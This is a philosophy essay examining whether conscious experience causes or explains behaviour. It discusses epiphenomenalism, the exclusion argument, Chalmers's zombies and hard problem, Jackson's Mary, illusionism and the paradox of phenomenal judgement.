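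A functional explanation risks being empty. In a play by Molière, a medical student explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Saying that she took a tablet because she was in a state that makes people take tablets is just as empty. The functional description avoids this only if it mentions enough other causes and effects. If the state also results from bright light, makes it hard to concentrate and fades with rest, we can predict that she will close the curtains and put off doing her accounts.

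With those additions, the functional sentence predicts her behaviour as well as the original does, but it leaves out that her head hurt. Someone who had never felt pain could use it to predict her movements without understanding why she bothered. This omission matters if explaining an action includes showing why it was worth doing from the agent's point of view, but not if it means identifying what made her arm move. An epiphenomenalist can accept that the feeling of pain makes the action intelligible and still deny that the feeling helped cause it.

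Few people deny that consciousness explains behaviour if the word means having information available for reasoning and speech, which Block calls access-consciousness. The dispute is over whether the felt quality of experience also explains behaviour.

Much of the psychological evidence does not test whether consciousness itself affects behaviour. Mathieson discusses a 2011 review by Roy Baumeister and colleagues of experiments on whether conscious thoughts cause behaviour. In some of these, people who planned when, where and how they would do something were two or three times as likely to do it. In another, people who had imagined themselves using cable television were more likely to be subscribers months later. These results show that planning and imagining affect behaviour. But the experimenters did not vary whether the plans were conscious, so the results do not show that being conscious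 of a plan helped. An experiment that did vary this would still have to separate the effect of how the plan felt from the effect of what the person could do with it.

Mathieson thinks researchers are too quick to assume that feeling can be separated from function. Pain typically makes people avoid things, and he suggests it does so because of how it feels. If the feeling is part of what plays this functional role, then a description of the role also describes the hurting, even without using the word. That would answer epiphenomenalists, but they deny that the feeling plays any such role, so the claim that it does needs its own argument.

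### The missing domino

Carroll denies that experience needs any new physics, but he has no doubt that conscious states explain behaviour. He thinks that people can describe the same situation at several levels, each with its own vocabulary, and that many different arrangements of particles correspond to a single conscious state. Someone who hears that a woman "was conscious of being watched" can predict fairly reliably what she will do. Learning which brain states correspond to her conscious state would not make the predictions any less reliable, just as discovering that water is H₂O did not stop it from putting out fires.

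This example makes a good case that conscious states can explain behaviour, but it does not depend much on feeling. A shoplifter who has noticed a guard will keep her hands out of her bag because she has the information that he is there. Carroll would not separate the feeling from such effects, since he thinks a suitable physical process is simply what people call consciousness at the higher level.

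Carroll is much less sympathetic to mental properties added to physics. He argues that a theory can leave out the experience and still predict the movement. This amounts to shortening P → M → B to P → B, where P is a physical state, M is a mental state that P fixes and B is a piece of behaviour. He concludes that adding M is, for all practical purposes, the same as saying that M has no effect on behaviour.

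The conclusion does not follow from the shortening alone. If three dominoes stand in a row and each always knocks over the next, someone can predict the last fall perfectly from the first without mentioning the middle domino. But the middle domino still knocks over the last one, which would stay standing if someone held the middle one upright.

Carroll compares dropping M to "integrating out", a procedure in which physicists remove a quantity from a theory and adjust the rest so that the predictions stay the same. In one kind of radioactive decay, a neutron turns into a proton and gives off an electron and an antineutrino. A heavy particle called the W boson carries the interaction, but at low energies physicists can leave it out and use Enrico Fermi's older theory, in which the four particles meet at a point. Fermi's theory works well because one of its constants already includes the W boson's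 influence. Physicists also integrate out "non-dynamical" quantities, which have no independent behaviour because other quantities fix them at every moment. Such a quantity may be only a convenience for calculation. Being able to drop M does not show whether it resembles the W boson or one of these non-dynamical quantities.

However, M differs from the middle domino. Once the first domino has fallen, a complete physical description of the table includes the middle one, and leaving it out would spoil the prediction. If M is non-physical, a complete physical description of the same moment leaves it out, but under the strict form of causal closure that description is still enough to determine the behaviour. This is the exclusion argument again, which may be sound, but it relies on closure and distinctness and isn't strengthened by the fact that the chain can be shortened.

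Bertrand Russell once took the demand for an indispensable cause much further. As Yablo describes his reasoning, a cause acts on a later event only through something in between, and once that intermediate event has happened, it no longer matters whether the original cause did. If causes must be indispensable, then no cause could come before its effect. Russell thought this discredited the idea of causation, but Yablo more sensibly takes it to discredit the demand, since an event can cause another even if the effect no longer depends on it once the intermediate event has happened.

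Some psychologists have mistakenly dismissed a conscious wish as a cause because something came before it. In 1985 Benjamin Libet asked people to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it and to note the position of a moving spot when the wish arose. Velmans (2002), in *How Could Conscious Experiences Affect Brains?*, reports that brain activity began to build up about 550 milliseconds before the movement and about 350 milliseconds before the wish. Henry Roediger and colleagues concluded that the wish could not have caused the movement. Mathieson answers that a cause can itself have a cause. The wish came about 200 milliseconds before the movement, so it could have been an intermediate cause, but the timing does not rule out that it was a side effect of the brain activity.

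### Inert feelings

In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) argues that experience is explanatorily irrelevant to behaviour. He finds this clearer than whether experience is a cause, which he leaves open. If the physical world is closed, every movement has a physical explanation that neither mentions experience nor implies that it exists.

One objection is that the same reasoning would make memory and temperature irrelevant. A sufficiently detailed account of nerve cells could explain why someone turned left at the church without using the word "memory", but nobody concludes that memory was irrelevant. Chalmers replies that explaining a man's wish for female company by saying he is male and unmarried does not make his being a bachelor irrelevant, because the explanation already describes him as one. Chalmers thinks a complete account of the nerve cells likewise includes the memory, and a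 complete account of molecules includes the temperature.

He denies that it includes the experience. One can imagine a zombie, a physical duplicate of a person that has no experience. The physical explanation of why the woman reaches for her tablets would apply equally to her zombie twin. Since the twin has no ache, the explanation cannot depend on one.

Chalmers thinks it reasonable to say that someone drew back from a flame because she felt pain. Laws of nature link pain to brain processes, which gives pain what he calls an indirect relevance to behaviour. But he thinks there is always a more basic explanation that leaves out the feeling. Pain is then rather like a barometer, which can predict a storm but doesn't cause it. He finds this merely surprising for most behaviour, such as a concert-goer's sigh, but much more troubling for what people say about their own experience.

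More controversially, Chalmers applies the same reasoning to views on which experience does have effects, including Russellian monism and the physicalist view that experience is physical even though nobody could deduce it from a physical description. He argues that on these views too, the whole physical explanation doesn't imply that anyone feels anything. Experience might then be a cause of the reaching but irrelevant to explaining it.

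This strange result depends on Chalmers's requirement that a factor is relevant only if the meaning of the explanation implies it. If the plumber who mended the sink is the man upstairs, then the man upstairs is surely relevant to why the sink works, although "the plumber mended it" does not imply anything about who lives upstairs. Chalmers could answer that a complete physical description of the building would reveal that they were the same man, while no physical description reveals that a brain process hurts. An identity theorist accepts this contrast but thinks that it reflects how people know about pain, and that the pain still caused the behaviour.

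In *Consciousness does not cause your actions*, Yetter-Chappell defends the epiphenomenalist view more directly. In her example, someone buys a falafel wrap and says that she felt hungry. Yetter-Chappell argues that physical things, including human bodies, have complete physical explanations, and that consciousness is something more than the physical. She concludes that consciousness does not explain what people do.

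Yetter-Chappell's conclusion doesn't follow from the existence of a complete physical explanation alone. A computer's program can explain what the computer prints even though a full history of its electrons would explain it too. To treat hunger differently, she also needs Chalmers's claim that the physical account already includes the program but leaves out the feeling of hunger.

Yetter-Chappell argues that people are bad at detecting causes, in reply to the many who think feelings obviously affect behaviour. Suppose a screen is placed so well that a viewer takes Serena Williams's tennis match to be live. The racket seems to send the ball over the net, but the screen shows only pixels changing colour, and the picture of the racket does nothing to the picture of the ball. She thinks people similarly notice a desire followed by a movement and infer that the desire caused the movement. The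 Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same reasoning in Huxley, who compared consciousness to the sound a clock's bell makes when struck.

The screen example shows that an impression of causation can be mistaken, but most such impressions are correct, and people know this one is mistaken because they know how screens work. For feelings, the corresponding evidence would have to come from closure and distinctness. The example is more useful for showing how something inert can still have explanatory value. A viewer who sees the racket swing can predict where the picture of the ball will go, because both pictures come from a real match. If epiphenomenalism is true, hunger predicts the purchase of a falafel wrap for a similar reason.

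Yetter-Chappell also denies that her view makes consciousness unimportant. She says experience makes a life worth living and explains what people feel and who they are. On her view, it fails to explain only the movements of limbs and vocal cords.

### Two points of view

Clark thinks that even "epiphenomenal" is the wrong word for experience. Nobody has ever observed an experience from outside, only the brain activity and behaviour that go with it. He argues that a scientific explanation may use only what several observers could check, so experiences cannot appear in one. An engineer can check that Huxley's steam whistle does not turn the locomotive's wheels, but nobody can inspect an experience in this way, so Clark thinks it makes no sense to say either that it causes behaviour or that it doesn't. Experiences belong to a separate, first-person way of explaining things, in which "I winced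 because it hurt" is a valid explanation.

In his view, people are using a convenient fiction when they explain someone else's behaviour by her pain. He expects the practice to continue and sees little harm in it. Pain accompanies certain brain states so reliably that it would be just as useful for predicting behaviour after neuroscientists had filled in every detail.

Clark's standard for scientific explanation seems too strict. Nobody sees a neutrino, but physicists at CERN counted the types of neutrino from how quickly Z bosons decay. Scientists accept private or hidden things whose effects others can check. Clark could reply that experiences have no such effects, but that is the point in dispute. He also takes privacy to show that a pain cannot be identical to anything in the brain, since someone watching the brain would not see the pain. An identity theorist can answer that having a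 brain state and looking at it are two relations to the same thing.

Velmans also starts from the privacy of experience, but he gives the first-person explanation a higher standing. He thinks each person has one mental life, which that person knows from the inside and others can know from the outside. Suppose a man imagines lying in a green field, his breathing slows, and he says the image relaxed him. A physiologist would find no image in his head, but could in principle trace the whole process through the brain areas that represent the scene. Velmans thinks the image and the brain activity carry the same information in different forms, and that a full account needs both.

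He calls "The image slowed his breathing" a mixed-perspective explanation, because it begins with something the person experiences and ends with something an observer measures. Such explanations can be more useful than purely physical ones because the person can act on them. He can hold on to the image or make it more vivid, but he would not know how to set about changing the activity of his visual cortex.

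This usefulness does not settle whether the felt image slows the breathing. If the two accounts describe a single process, the image has whatever effects the process has, much as identity theorists say. If they describe two aspects of it, one can still ask which aspect slows the breathing. Velmans compares experienced thoughts to the billiard balls a player sees. What the player sees represents the balls accurately enough for him to pot the red, but the balls move because of what they are, not because of his experience of them. An epiphenomenalist could likewise say that the experience of pain does not cause behaviour.

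### Placebo pain relief

A placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient, such as a sugar tablet. If the woman's headache eases after she takes one, the tablet's chemistry does not explain why. The natural explanation is that she expected it to work, and many people take this as proof that the mind affects the body.

Sceptics such as Petr Skrabanek and James McCormick, writing in 1989, replied that placebos change only how ill people feel. They accepted that one mental state could affect another but doubted that it could affect a disease. Velmans cites an experiment that counts against this view. In 1988 Hashish and colleagues used an impressive ultrasound machine to treat people who had just had wisdom teeth out. The treatment reduced pain, jaw tightness and swelling whether or not the machine was producing ultrasound. By the difference-making test, something about receiving the treatment,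 not the ultrasound, explains the improvement.

All of this is compatible with causal closure. Seeing the machine changes the patient's brain, and the brain influences pain and inflammation through nerves and hormones. The body also makes its own opioids, and researchers can reduce some placebo pain relief with naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors. A physiologist could therefore hope to trace the effect from the patient's eyes to her jaw through physical causes alone.

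Expectation explains placebo effects at a better level of detail than any one patient's physical history does. One patient sees a machine, another swallows a tablet and a third listens to a confident doctor. Their senses receive quite different signals, but they all expect to get better. Someone who knew only the physical details of each case could easily miss this shared expectation.

It is much less clear that the expectation has to feel like anything. A felt expectation is also a brain state that carries information about what is likely to happen, and that information might be enough to produce the effect. To test this, researchers would need to compare patients whose expectations played the same role in the brain but felt different. Nobody knows how to do this, because any way of changing the feeling would also change other things in the brain, as ketanserin does.

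Biofeedback, in which people learn to control a bodily process by watching or listening to a signal from it, comes a little closer. Velmans quotes a 1996 account by Bernard Baars and Katharine McGovern. An electrode picks up the activity of a single motor unit in the thumb (the muscle fibre and the nerve cell that controls it), and a loudspeaker plays each signal as a click. People learn to control the unit in about ten minutes, and after half an hour some can play drumrolls on it. They do not learn if the clicks are too faint to notice or if something distracts them from the clicks.

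So the learning seems to need consciousness in some sense. But someone who doesn't notice a click also can't use it to guide her efforts. The experiment therefore shows that access to the click matters, but leaves open whether the experience of hearing it does. Block found the same gap in arguments from blindsight.

An epiphenomenalist can account for the sugar tablet in the same way. The neural basis of the woman's expectation reduces the activity that underlies her pain. This reduced activity makes her head hurt less and leads her to say so. The epiphenomenalist predicts the same relief and the same words as someone who thinks that hope itself eased the pain.

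## The objection that physics leaves out what experience is like

An epiphenomenalist can explain why the woman says her headache has eased, but she might reply that nobody has explained why it hurt. According to this objection, a complete physical account of her afternoon would cover every movement of her hand and every word she spoke but wouldn't explain why any of it felt like anything.

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, set out the opposing view, that there is nothing left to explain, before rejecting it. It has four steps:

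1. The laws of physics are closed. Given the complete state of a physical system, they predict its state a moment later.
2. A brain is a physical system, so the laws predict its states too.
3. A future neuroscientist could therefore measure the brain of someone looking at a red rose and predict that he will soon say he is experiencing the beautiful redness of red.
4. The prediction covers everything that happens, so nothing is left to explain.

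The objection is that step 4 mistakes a prediction of behaviour for an explanation of experience. An engineer could make a device that says "I see red" whenever light of a certain wavelength reaches its sensor, and could explain everything it does without supposing that it sees anything. The neuroscientist's account of how light from the rose leads to the man's words is far more complicated, but it is the same kind of explanation.

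Their other illustration works less well. A perfect computer simulation of a rainstorm predicts where every drop will fall, but it isn't wet. An explanation doesn't have to share the properties of what it explains, just as a meteorology textbook can explain why rain makes people wet without being wet itself.

In the version they reject, the feeling of redness is either an inert by-product or the brain process itself. Perhaps nothing is left to explain if the feeling is the brain process, but someone can still ask why the brain would produce an inert by-product.

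### Explaining and being explained

Experience might explain nothing that people do and still need an explanation of its own. In Huxley's analogy, the steam whistle does nothing to turn the wheels, so an engineer can leave it out when explaining how the locomotive moves. A passenger can still sensibly ask why the whistle sounds, and why at that pitch.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked Chalmers for independent evidence that would justify postulating experience. Chalmers replied, in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, that experience is "a phenomenon to be explained in its own right", not something we came to believe in because it explained other things. Wolfgang Pauli, by contrast, proposed the neutrino in 1930 because energy seemed to go missing in some radioactive decays, and if someone had found the energy elsewhere, physicists would have had no reason to believe in neutrinos.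 If Chalmers is right, we can't dismiss experience by showing that nobody needs it to explain behaviour.

In *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)*, Carroll compares a purely physical world with one that is fundamentally made of consciousness, where matter obeys exactly the same equations. Consciousness plays no part in explaining what people do in the second world, so he concludes that it isn't the consciousness he cares about. He likens the two worlds to a wooden table and an iron table, each with a coffee cup on it. The cup doesn't fall because there is a table under it, whatever the table is made of.

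Carroll is right about the cup. But if someone touches both tables and asks why one feels colder, the answer is that it's made of iron. The material is irrelevant to one question and answers the other. Similarly, experience could be irrelevant to why people say what they say, and we could still ask why they have any. (Carroll also argues that people in the purely physical world would claim just as sincerely to have experiences. This raises a separate problem, which is how anyone could know about an experience that causes nothing.)

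### The hard problem

Chalmers divides the questions about consciousness into easy problems and a hard one. The easy problems include how the brain tells things apart, combines information and produces reports. Nobody has fully solved them, but they are all about how a system performs some function, so finding the mechanism solves them. For example, neuroscientists will have explained sensorimotor integration once they know how the brain brings together information from different senses and uses it to control movement. The hard problem is why performing any of these functions comes with experience.

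His argument that physics can't solve it goes roughly like this:

1. Physical theories describe structure and dynamics, that is, how things are arranged and how the arrangement changes.
2. Facts about structure and dynamics imply only more facts of the same sort, including facts about what functions larger systems perform.
3. Explaining experience requires explaining something other than structure and function.
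4. So no purely physical theory explains experience.

The philosopher Joseph Levine had already named the missing step the "explanatory gap" in 1983. He favoured identifying experiences with physical processes, so believing in the gap doesn't make someone a dualist.

Critics mostly attack premise 3. Dennett imagines a vitalist who accepts everything biologists say about reproduction, growth and metabolism, and then complains that they haven't explained life. Paul Churchland imagines a similar complaint that electromagnetism doesn't fully explain light. Chalmers answers that real vitalists asked a question about functions, namely how a merely physical system could do such complicated things, and biologists answered it. Anyone who feels that electromagnetism leaves something out is probably thinking of what it is like to see light, and explaining that is part of the hard problem.

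These answers seem right, but they leave premise 3 resting mainly on what people find when they consider their own experience. Chalmers mentions informal surveys in which a large majority thought something besides functions needed explaining, even at Tufts, where Dennett taught. Such surveys put the burden of proof on Dennett, but they don't show that the majority is right.

Hardcastle, in *The Why of Consciousness*, accepts that science will never satisfy people who find consciousness mysterious, and doesn't think this matters. Suppose experience turns out to be some component of brain activity, which she calls C. She compares someone who still asks why C should feel like anything to a "water-mysterian", who accepts all of chemistry but still wants to know why water is H₂O and not some other substance, XYZ. A chemist has nothing more to tell him. She thinks people puzzled by C need to change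 their concept of consciousness, just as the water-mysterian needs to change his concept of water.

Hardcastle rejects one reply a materialist could give, that experience being C is just a brute fact, like the existence of gravity. Scientists accept only a few facts without explanation, and these concern the most basic ingredients of the universe, so a brute fact about one kind of biological tissue would be very odd. She expects the identity to seem reasonable once scientists can fit it into a larger theory of the mind and brain, as they have fitted water being H2O into chemistry.

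Chalmers replies that the identity Hardcastle proposes is brute, meaning that nobody can derive it from anything else. To be a gene is roughly to store and pass on hereditary traits. Someone who knew this, and knew how DNA behaves, could work out that genes are made of DNA. Nobody could work out that C hurts from how nerve cells behave. Elsewhere in science, he says, the only brute links are fundamental laws. If Hardcastle insists on calling this one an identity, he will eventually stop arguing with her, because their theories would explain experience in the same way.

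His argument about explanation is stronger. Until someone produces the larger theory, saying that pain is C doesn't explain why C hurts. But the choice between "identity" and "law" matters a great deal for whether pain does anything. If pain is identical to C, it can move a hand towards some tablets, whereas if a law merely links the two, pain is still open to the exclusion argument. Hardcastle could therefore be right that pain makes people act, even without closing the explanatory gap.

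### What Mary learns

The most famous example of something physics seems to leave out comes from Jackson's *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982). ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience.) Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning about the world from a black-and-white television. She knows every physical fact, including everything about how people see colour. Information Philosopher's *Frank Jackson* reproduces the original passage, in which she discovers exactly how light from the sky leads someone to contract his vocal cords and say "The sky is blue". So Mary can explain people's behaviour as completely as epiphenomenalism requires. Then someone lets her out and she sees colours for the first time.

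Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, gives the argument in this form:

1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. Before her release, she doesn't know everything there is to know about them, because she learns something about them when she gets out.
3. So there are truths about people that the physical account leaves out.

It matters that these premises are about other people. A physicalist would expect Mary to learn something about her own experience of red, since she had never had one. But while she was studying other people's brains, they were already having this experience when they looked at ripe tomatoes. Jackson's argument doesn't depend on Mary being unable to imagine red, because if physicalism were true, she would have known what seeing red was like and wouldn't have needed to imagine it. He also finds it very hard to believe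 that she could have worked out what seeing red was like by reasoning more carefully from what she already knew.

Paul Churchland objected that the same argument would show dualism to be incomplete too. If a dualist had lectured Mary about ectoplasm and qualia over the same television, she would still learn something on leaving the room. Jackson answers that a black-and-white lecture could in principle contain everything in physics, but there is no reason to think it could contain everything about qualia. This seems right, because dualists don't claim that anyone could learn all the facts from a lecture.

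*Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, puts the number of published papers on Mary at more than a thousand. The best-known physicalist reply is that Mary gains an ability. According to Lewis's *What Experience Teaches* (1988), knowing what an experience is like is being able to remember, imagine and recognise it. Similarly, someone can know all the physics of bicycles without being able to ride one.

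David Lewis also described a device that stores descriptions of patterns, but recognises a pattern only by matching it to a template, which it makes when someone shows it an example. With a complete description of a pattern but no template, the device has all the information about the pattern but can't recognise it. Showing it an example gives it the ability to recognise the pattern, but no new information. Lewis thought people might be rather like this.

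Schwarz argues in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not* that almost everyone takes Lewis to deny that Mary gains any factual knowledge, overlooking what he meant by "information". For Lewis, information rules out possibilities. If physicalism is true, the physical facts settle all the others, so Mary had already ruled out every possibility except the actual one, and seeing red could not rule out any others. This account is consistent, but only someone who is already a physicalist has a reason to accept it.

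Jackson accepts that Mary gains abilities but doubts that she gains nothing else. He imagines her seeing a tomato and deciding that she now knows what other people experience when they see one. Then she remembers a lecture on scepticism about other minds and worries that she is generalising from a single case. Her abilities stay the same while she worries, so Jackson thinks she must be worrying about whether she has learned a fact.

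A physicalist can answer that Mary is wondering whether other people who see tomatoes are in the state she has just been in, and that she could settle this factual question by comparing her brain with theirs. Jackson would say the comparison tells her only that the brains match. Each side is relying on its own view of what a brain state is. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* makes a similar complaint about Lewis's reply. To find out whether Mary gains only abilities, we first have to decide whether she learns a fact, which was the original question. Jackson admits he can't prove that she learns a fact.

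### Zombies and the mirror argument

Chalmers used zombies to argue that experience is irrelevant to explaining behaviour. He also uses them to argue that it isn't physical. Frankish (2007), in *The Anti-Zombie Argument*, gives the reasoning in four lines:

1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are metaphysically possible.
3. If zombies are metaphysically possible, consciousness is not physical.
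4. So consciousness is not physical.

Something is metaphysically possible if the world could have contained it, perhaps with different laws of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* notes that few people, if any, think zombies exist, and the argument doesn't depend on their existence.

Premise 3 is the least controversial. Anyone who copied a house brick for brick would have copied the house, because the house is nothing over and above the arranged bricks. But if someone could copy all the physical facts about a person without copying her experience, her experience would be something over and above those facts.

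"Conceivable" in premise 1 means that no amount of better reasoning would reveal a contradiction. Even some opponents of epiphenomenalism accept something close to this. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) rejects the idea that consciousness is an inert by-product and gives significant credence to undiscovered laws connecting it with matter. But the paper also says that, on present knowledge, imagining the same material events with different experiences or none is logically consistent.

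The trouble with premise 2 is that people can imagine impossible things when they don't know enough. *Zombies Must Be Dualists* (Nautilus, 2016), an extract from one of Carroll's books, gives the example of Joseph Priestley, who isolated oxygen in 1774. Priestley could easily have imagined water without oxygen, because he didn't know what water was made of.

Defenders of the zombie argument reply that Priestley would have imagined something possible but described it wrongly. A clear, drinkable liquid without oxygen could exist, but it wouldn't be water. They say nobody can make this mistake about pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain, and if the woman's twin has nothing that feels like a headache, the twin has no headache.

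Carroll has a cleverer reply, which is to run the argument in reverse:

1. Physicalist consciousness is conceivable.
2. Conceivability implies possibility.
3. If physicalist consciousness is possible, zombies are impossible.
4. So zombies are impossible.

Frankish's version of the argument shows why premise 3 holds. The premise looks too strong because it moves from what is possible to what is impossible everywhere. Frankish defines an anti-zombie as a creature with all of a person's physical properties, no non-physical ones, and exactly the same experiences. It lives in a world with all the physical facts of ours and nothing else. If such a world is possible, those facts are enough for experience. Our world has the same physical facts, so they must be enough here too, and no world could copy them without also having the experience.

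The zombie argument and its mirror image are both valid, but they can't both be sound. So either zombies or anti-zombies are inconceivable, or conceivability is a poor guide to possibility. Campbell, Copeland and Deng, in *The Inconceivable Popularity of Conceivability Arguments*, claim that every argument of this type, including Descartes's argument for dualism and a version of the ontological argument for God, has a mirror argument with a contradictory conclusion.

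Dualists usually answer that zombies are conceivable but anti-zombies are not. Chalmers gives this answer, and Sepetyi (2019) defends it in *Why Phenomenal Zombies Are Conceivable Whereas Anti-Zombies Are not*. Cutter similarly says in *The Inconceivability Argument* that nobody can positively conceive of someone having a vivid experience of pink wholly because of how colourless, insentient atoms move.

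A zombie does seem easier to imagine than an anti-zombie. We only have to take the experience away, whereas to imagine an anti-zombie in the way Cutter asks, we have to see how atoms could add up to a feeling. But taking the experience away may be easy only because people do it vaguely, by picturing an ordinary person and adding that she feels nothing. Carroll asks whether anyone can really do this without imagining any difference in how she behaves. A zombie that stubs its toe would still cry out and sincerely say that it hurts.

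Frankish calls the result a stand-off, and Carroll says that neither argument is likely to persuade people who accept the other. That seems fair. People find zombies conceivable when they already think of experience as separate from what the brain does, so the zombie example expresses that view vividly but is weak evidence for it.

### Whether experience only seems to exist

Illusionists answer the hard problem, Mary and the zombies in the same way, by denying that people have the felt qualities that physics supposedly leaves out. Mind Matters (2022) reports that Frankish thinks anyone who fully understood how all the nerve cells in a brain work would stop feeling that the explanation was incomplete.

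The best case for illusionism starts from the fact that people say their heads hurt, and some add that no physical theory could capture how it feels. Saying these things is behaviour, so if physics determines behaviour, why people say them has a physical explanation.

An illusionist might explain people's belief in felt qualities by suggesting that the brain tracks its own activity in a drastically simplified form, much as a computer screen shows a file as an icon and leaves out the electronics. To someone relying on this simplified picture, a headache would seem simple, private and unlike anything physical, and she would describe it that way whether or not it was. If scientists could fully explain the belief in felt qualities without mentioning such qualities, the belief would be much weaker evidence that they exist. Illusionists also need no extra laws of nature to connect feelings with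 brains, and the exclusion argument doesn't threaten their view.

Dennett reached a similar position by examining his own experience. He reported finding only reactions and abilities, such as being moved to tears, and claimed that nothing is left once you subtract them. Chalmers objects that this list omits the most obvious items, such as the visual field itself. He adds that even if nothing were left, this wouldn't prove much, and gives an example from the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg. If you take away a colour's hue, perhaps nothing worth calling a colour remains, but colours also have brightness and saturation. Reactions could likewise be necessary for an experience without being all there is to it.

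The standard answer to illusionism is that seeming is itself an experience. A straight stick half under water looks bent, and we can separate how it looks from how it is, but we can't do this with a headache. If the woman's head seems to her to hurt, then it hurts. So a world where people only seem to have experiences would still contain experiences.

Illusionists reply that "seem" can also mean being inclined to judge, which doesn't require any feeling. A set of figures can seem wrong to an accountant in this sense if she is inclined to judge that they are wrong, even if they have no special look. Illusionists say that experience seems to exist in the same way. Chalmers complains that Dennett assumes without argument that the only seemings that need explaining are dispositions to react and report. Chalmers is right that this needs an argument, but so does the claim that a seeming always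 involves a feeling.

So the standard answer doesn't refute illusionism, but it shows that an illusionist must believe a burn seems agonising only in roughly the way that the figures seem wrong, as a judgement that comes with strong reactions. Most people will find that harder to believe than anything a dualist says. Bekkers and Ciaunica think one can coherently deny that anything is left to explain, but they object that the denial explains away too much, since it discards what people are most certain of. They then openly take the reality of irreducible experience as an axiom, which an illusionist can reject.

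### Whom the objection hits

The objection doesn't challenge the claim that every bodily movement has a sufficient physical cause, or the claim that experience adds nothing to the explanation of behaviour. Mary can trace the words "The sky is blue" back to the light, and a zombie reaches for the tablets exactly as its twin does.

The objection does challenge the much bigger claim that physics explains everything. People impressed by the physics of nerves and muscles sometimes move from the claim that physics explains behavior to this bigger one, but epiphenomenalists don't need it. They believe that people have felt experiences and that physics explains only what people do, so they can agree that physics can't explain what pain is like.

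An epiphenomenalist can use this objection. The exclusion argument needs the premise that experience is distinct from its neural basis. Neither the physics nor the drug trials established that premise, but the Mary and zombie arguments are meant to. If they succeed, anyone who accepts the exclusion argument's other premises has to conclude that experience has no physical effects. Jackson's "Epiphenomenal Qualia" (1982) used Mary to argue that physicalism leaves out qualia, and it defended the view that qualia have no effects on the physical world.

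Someone who accepts distinctness doesn't have to be an epiphenomenalist, because she can reject causal closure and be an interactionist instead. An interactionist can still use the zombie argument, even though she thinks a body without experience would behave differently. Frankish points out that she can imagine a world where some physical process has the effects that experience has in ours, and then ask whether the people there could lack experience. Russellian monists can also accept much of the objection, because they think physics omits the inner nature of matter.

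The objection is more serious for physicalists. An identity theorist who can't say why C hurts may still be right that pain moves the hand, but she can't claim to have explained pain. Epiphenomenalists have a similar problem, because calling experience a by-product doesn't explain which brain processes produce which experiences. If brains do produce experiences, presumably some laws determine this, but nobody knows what they are. Chalmers suggests looking for them by matching experiences with brain processes and then searching for simple principles behind the matches.

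Jackson himself later changed sides. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he gives up the argument because of how Mary comes to know what red is like. Light reaches her eyes, her brain changes and a memory trace remains. This whole process has a physical explanation, and Jackson thinks people shouldn't hold opinions that go beyond what the best explanation of those opinions requires. Mary therefore has no good reason to think she has learned about anything non-physical.

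He still had to explain why it seems so obvious that she has. Learning about complicated relationships usually takes work. For example, a traveller in Chicago who wants to know whether the weather is typical for the time of year has to collect information from several sources. Jackson suggests that seeing red gives people information about complicated relationships at a glance, so they mistake it for information about a simple inner quality. Because no physical quality fits, they conclude that this quality must be non-physical.

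Jackson calls his rule about opinions a rough one, and he assumes that interactionism is false when he applies it. An interactionist would say that the felt redness helped cause Mary's new belief, but an epiphenomenalist can't, because he agrees with Jackson that the causes were all physical. Jackson already accepted this in 1982, but he later came to doubt that Mary could learn about a quality that had played no part in changing her mind.

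## Whether people could know and report experiences that cause nothing

Jackson's doubt about Mary applies to anyone who has said that something hurts. When the woman with the headache says "My head hurts", she moves her lips, tongue and vocal cords. If epiphenomenalism is true, the ache does nothing to move them. Activity in her brain produces the words, and would apparently produce them even if she felt nothing. It is then hard to see why she or her doctor should take the words as evidence of an ache.

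Philosophers call this the self-stultification objection, because epiphenomenalists seem to undermine themselves. They claim to know that people have experiences and that these experiences cause nothing physical. If they are right, no experience ever helped to make anyone say so, and a world of zombies would contain the same books in defence of epiphenomenalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the most powerful reason for rejecting the view. The objection has two premises:

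1. Nobody knows about an experience unless it helped to cause her belief that she is having it.
2. If epiphenomenalism is true, no experience helps to cause a belief that affects what people say.

So if epiphenomenalism is true, nobody who says "I am in pain" is expressing knowledge of a pain. Premise 2 follows from the definition of epiphenomenalism. If the ache caused a belief and the belief moved the woman's lips, the ache would have a physical effect. Epiphenomenalists therefore have to reject premise 1.

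### The paradox of phenomenal judgement

Chalmers argues that experience is irrelevant to explaining behaviour, but he clearly states a difficulty for this view. He uses "judgement" for a state that disposes someone to say certain things and act accordingly, whether or not she feels anything. Someone who judges that LSD produces bizarre colours, for instance, will tend to say so, and will seek the drug out or avoid it. Zombies make judgements in this sense. Few people would mind if scientists could explain a judgement about the world, such as "That's red!", without mentioning experience. The difficulty is that, on Chalmers's view, the same should be possible for judgements about experience itself, such as "I'm having a red sensation now" and "Sensations are mysterious".

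He calls the trouble the paradox of phenomenal judgement. It consists of four claims that are hard to believe together:

1. The physical world is causally closed.
2. A complete physical account of a person includes her judgements about experience.
3. A complete physical account of her does not include her experience.
4. She knows that she has experiences.

The first two claims imply that every judgement about experience has a physical explanation. According to the third, this explanation neither mentions experience nor implies that there is any. This is hard to reconcile with the fourth claim, because when people know a fact, that fact usually helps to explain why they believe it. For example, people believe in stars partly because there are stars. An atheist, by contrast, explains belief in gods by people's insecurity and need for shared ritual, and takes the success of this explanation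 as a reason to doubt that there are gods. A successful explanation of belief in experience that doesn't involve experience seems to give the same reason to doubt that there is any.

Chalmers thinks scientists may well succeed in explaining the belief. He imagines a machine that recognises objects and can reflect on what it perceives. If asked how it knows that there is a red tricycle in front of it, the machine would probably not list its active sensors, since an efficient designer would not give it access to them. It would more likely answer that it just sees the tricycle. If it kept reflecting, it might start to wonder why red looks the way it does. Explaining this would not require supposing that the machine felt anything. Chalmers considers this the best argument for denying or reducing experience, and says he would use it if he were a reductionist. He resists it because he thinks experience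 needs explaining whether or not it explains what people say.

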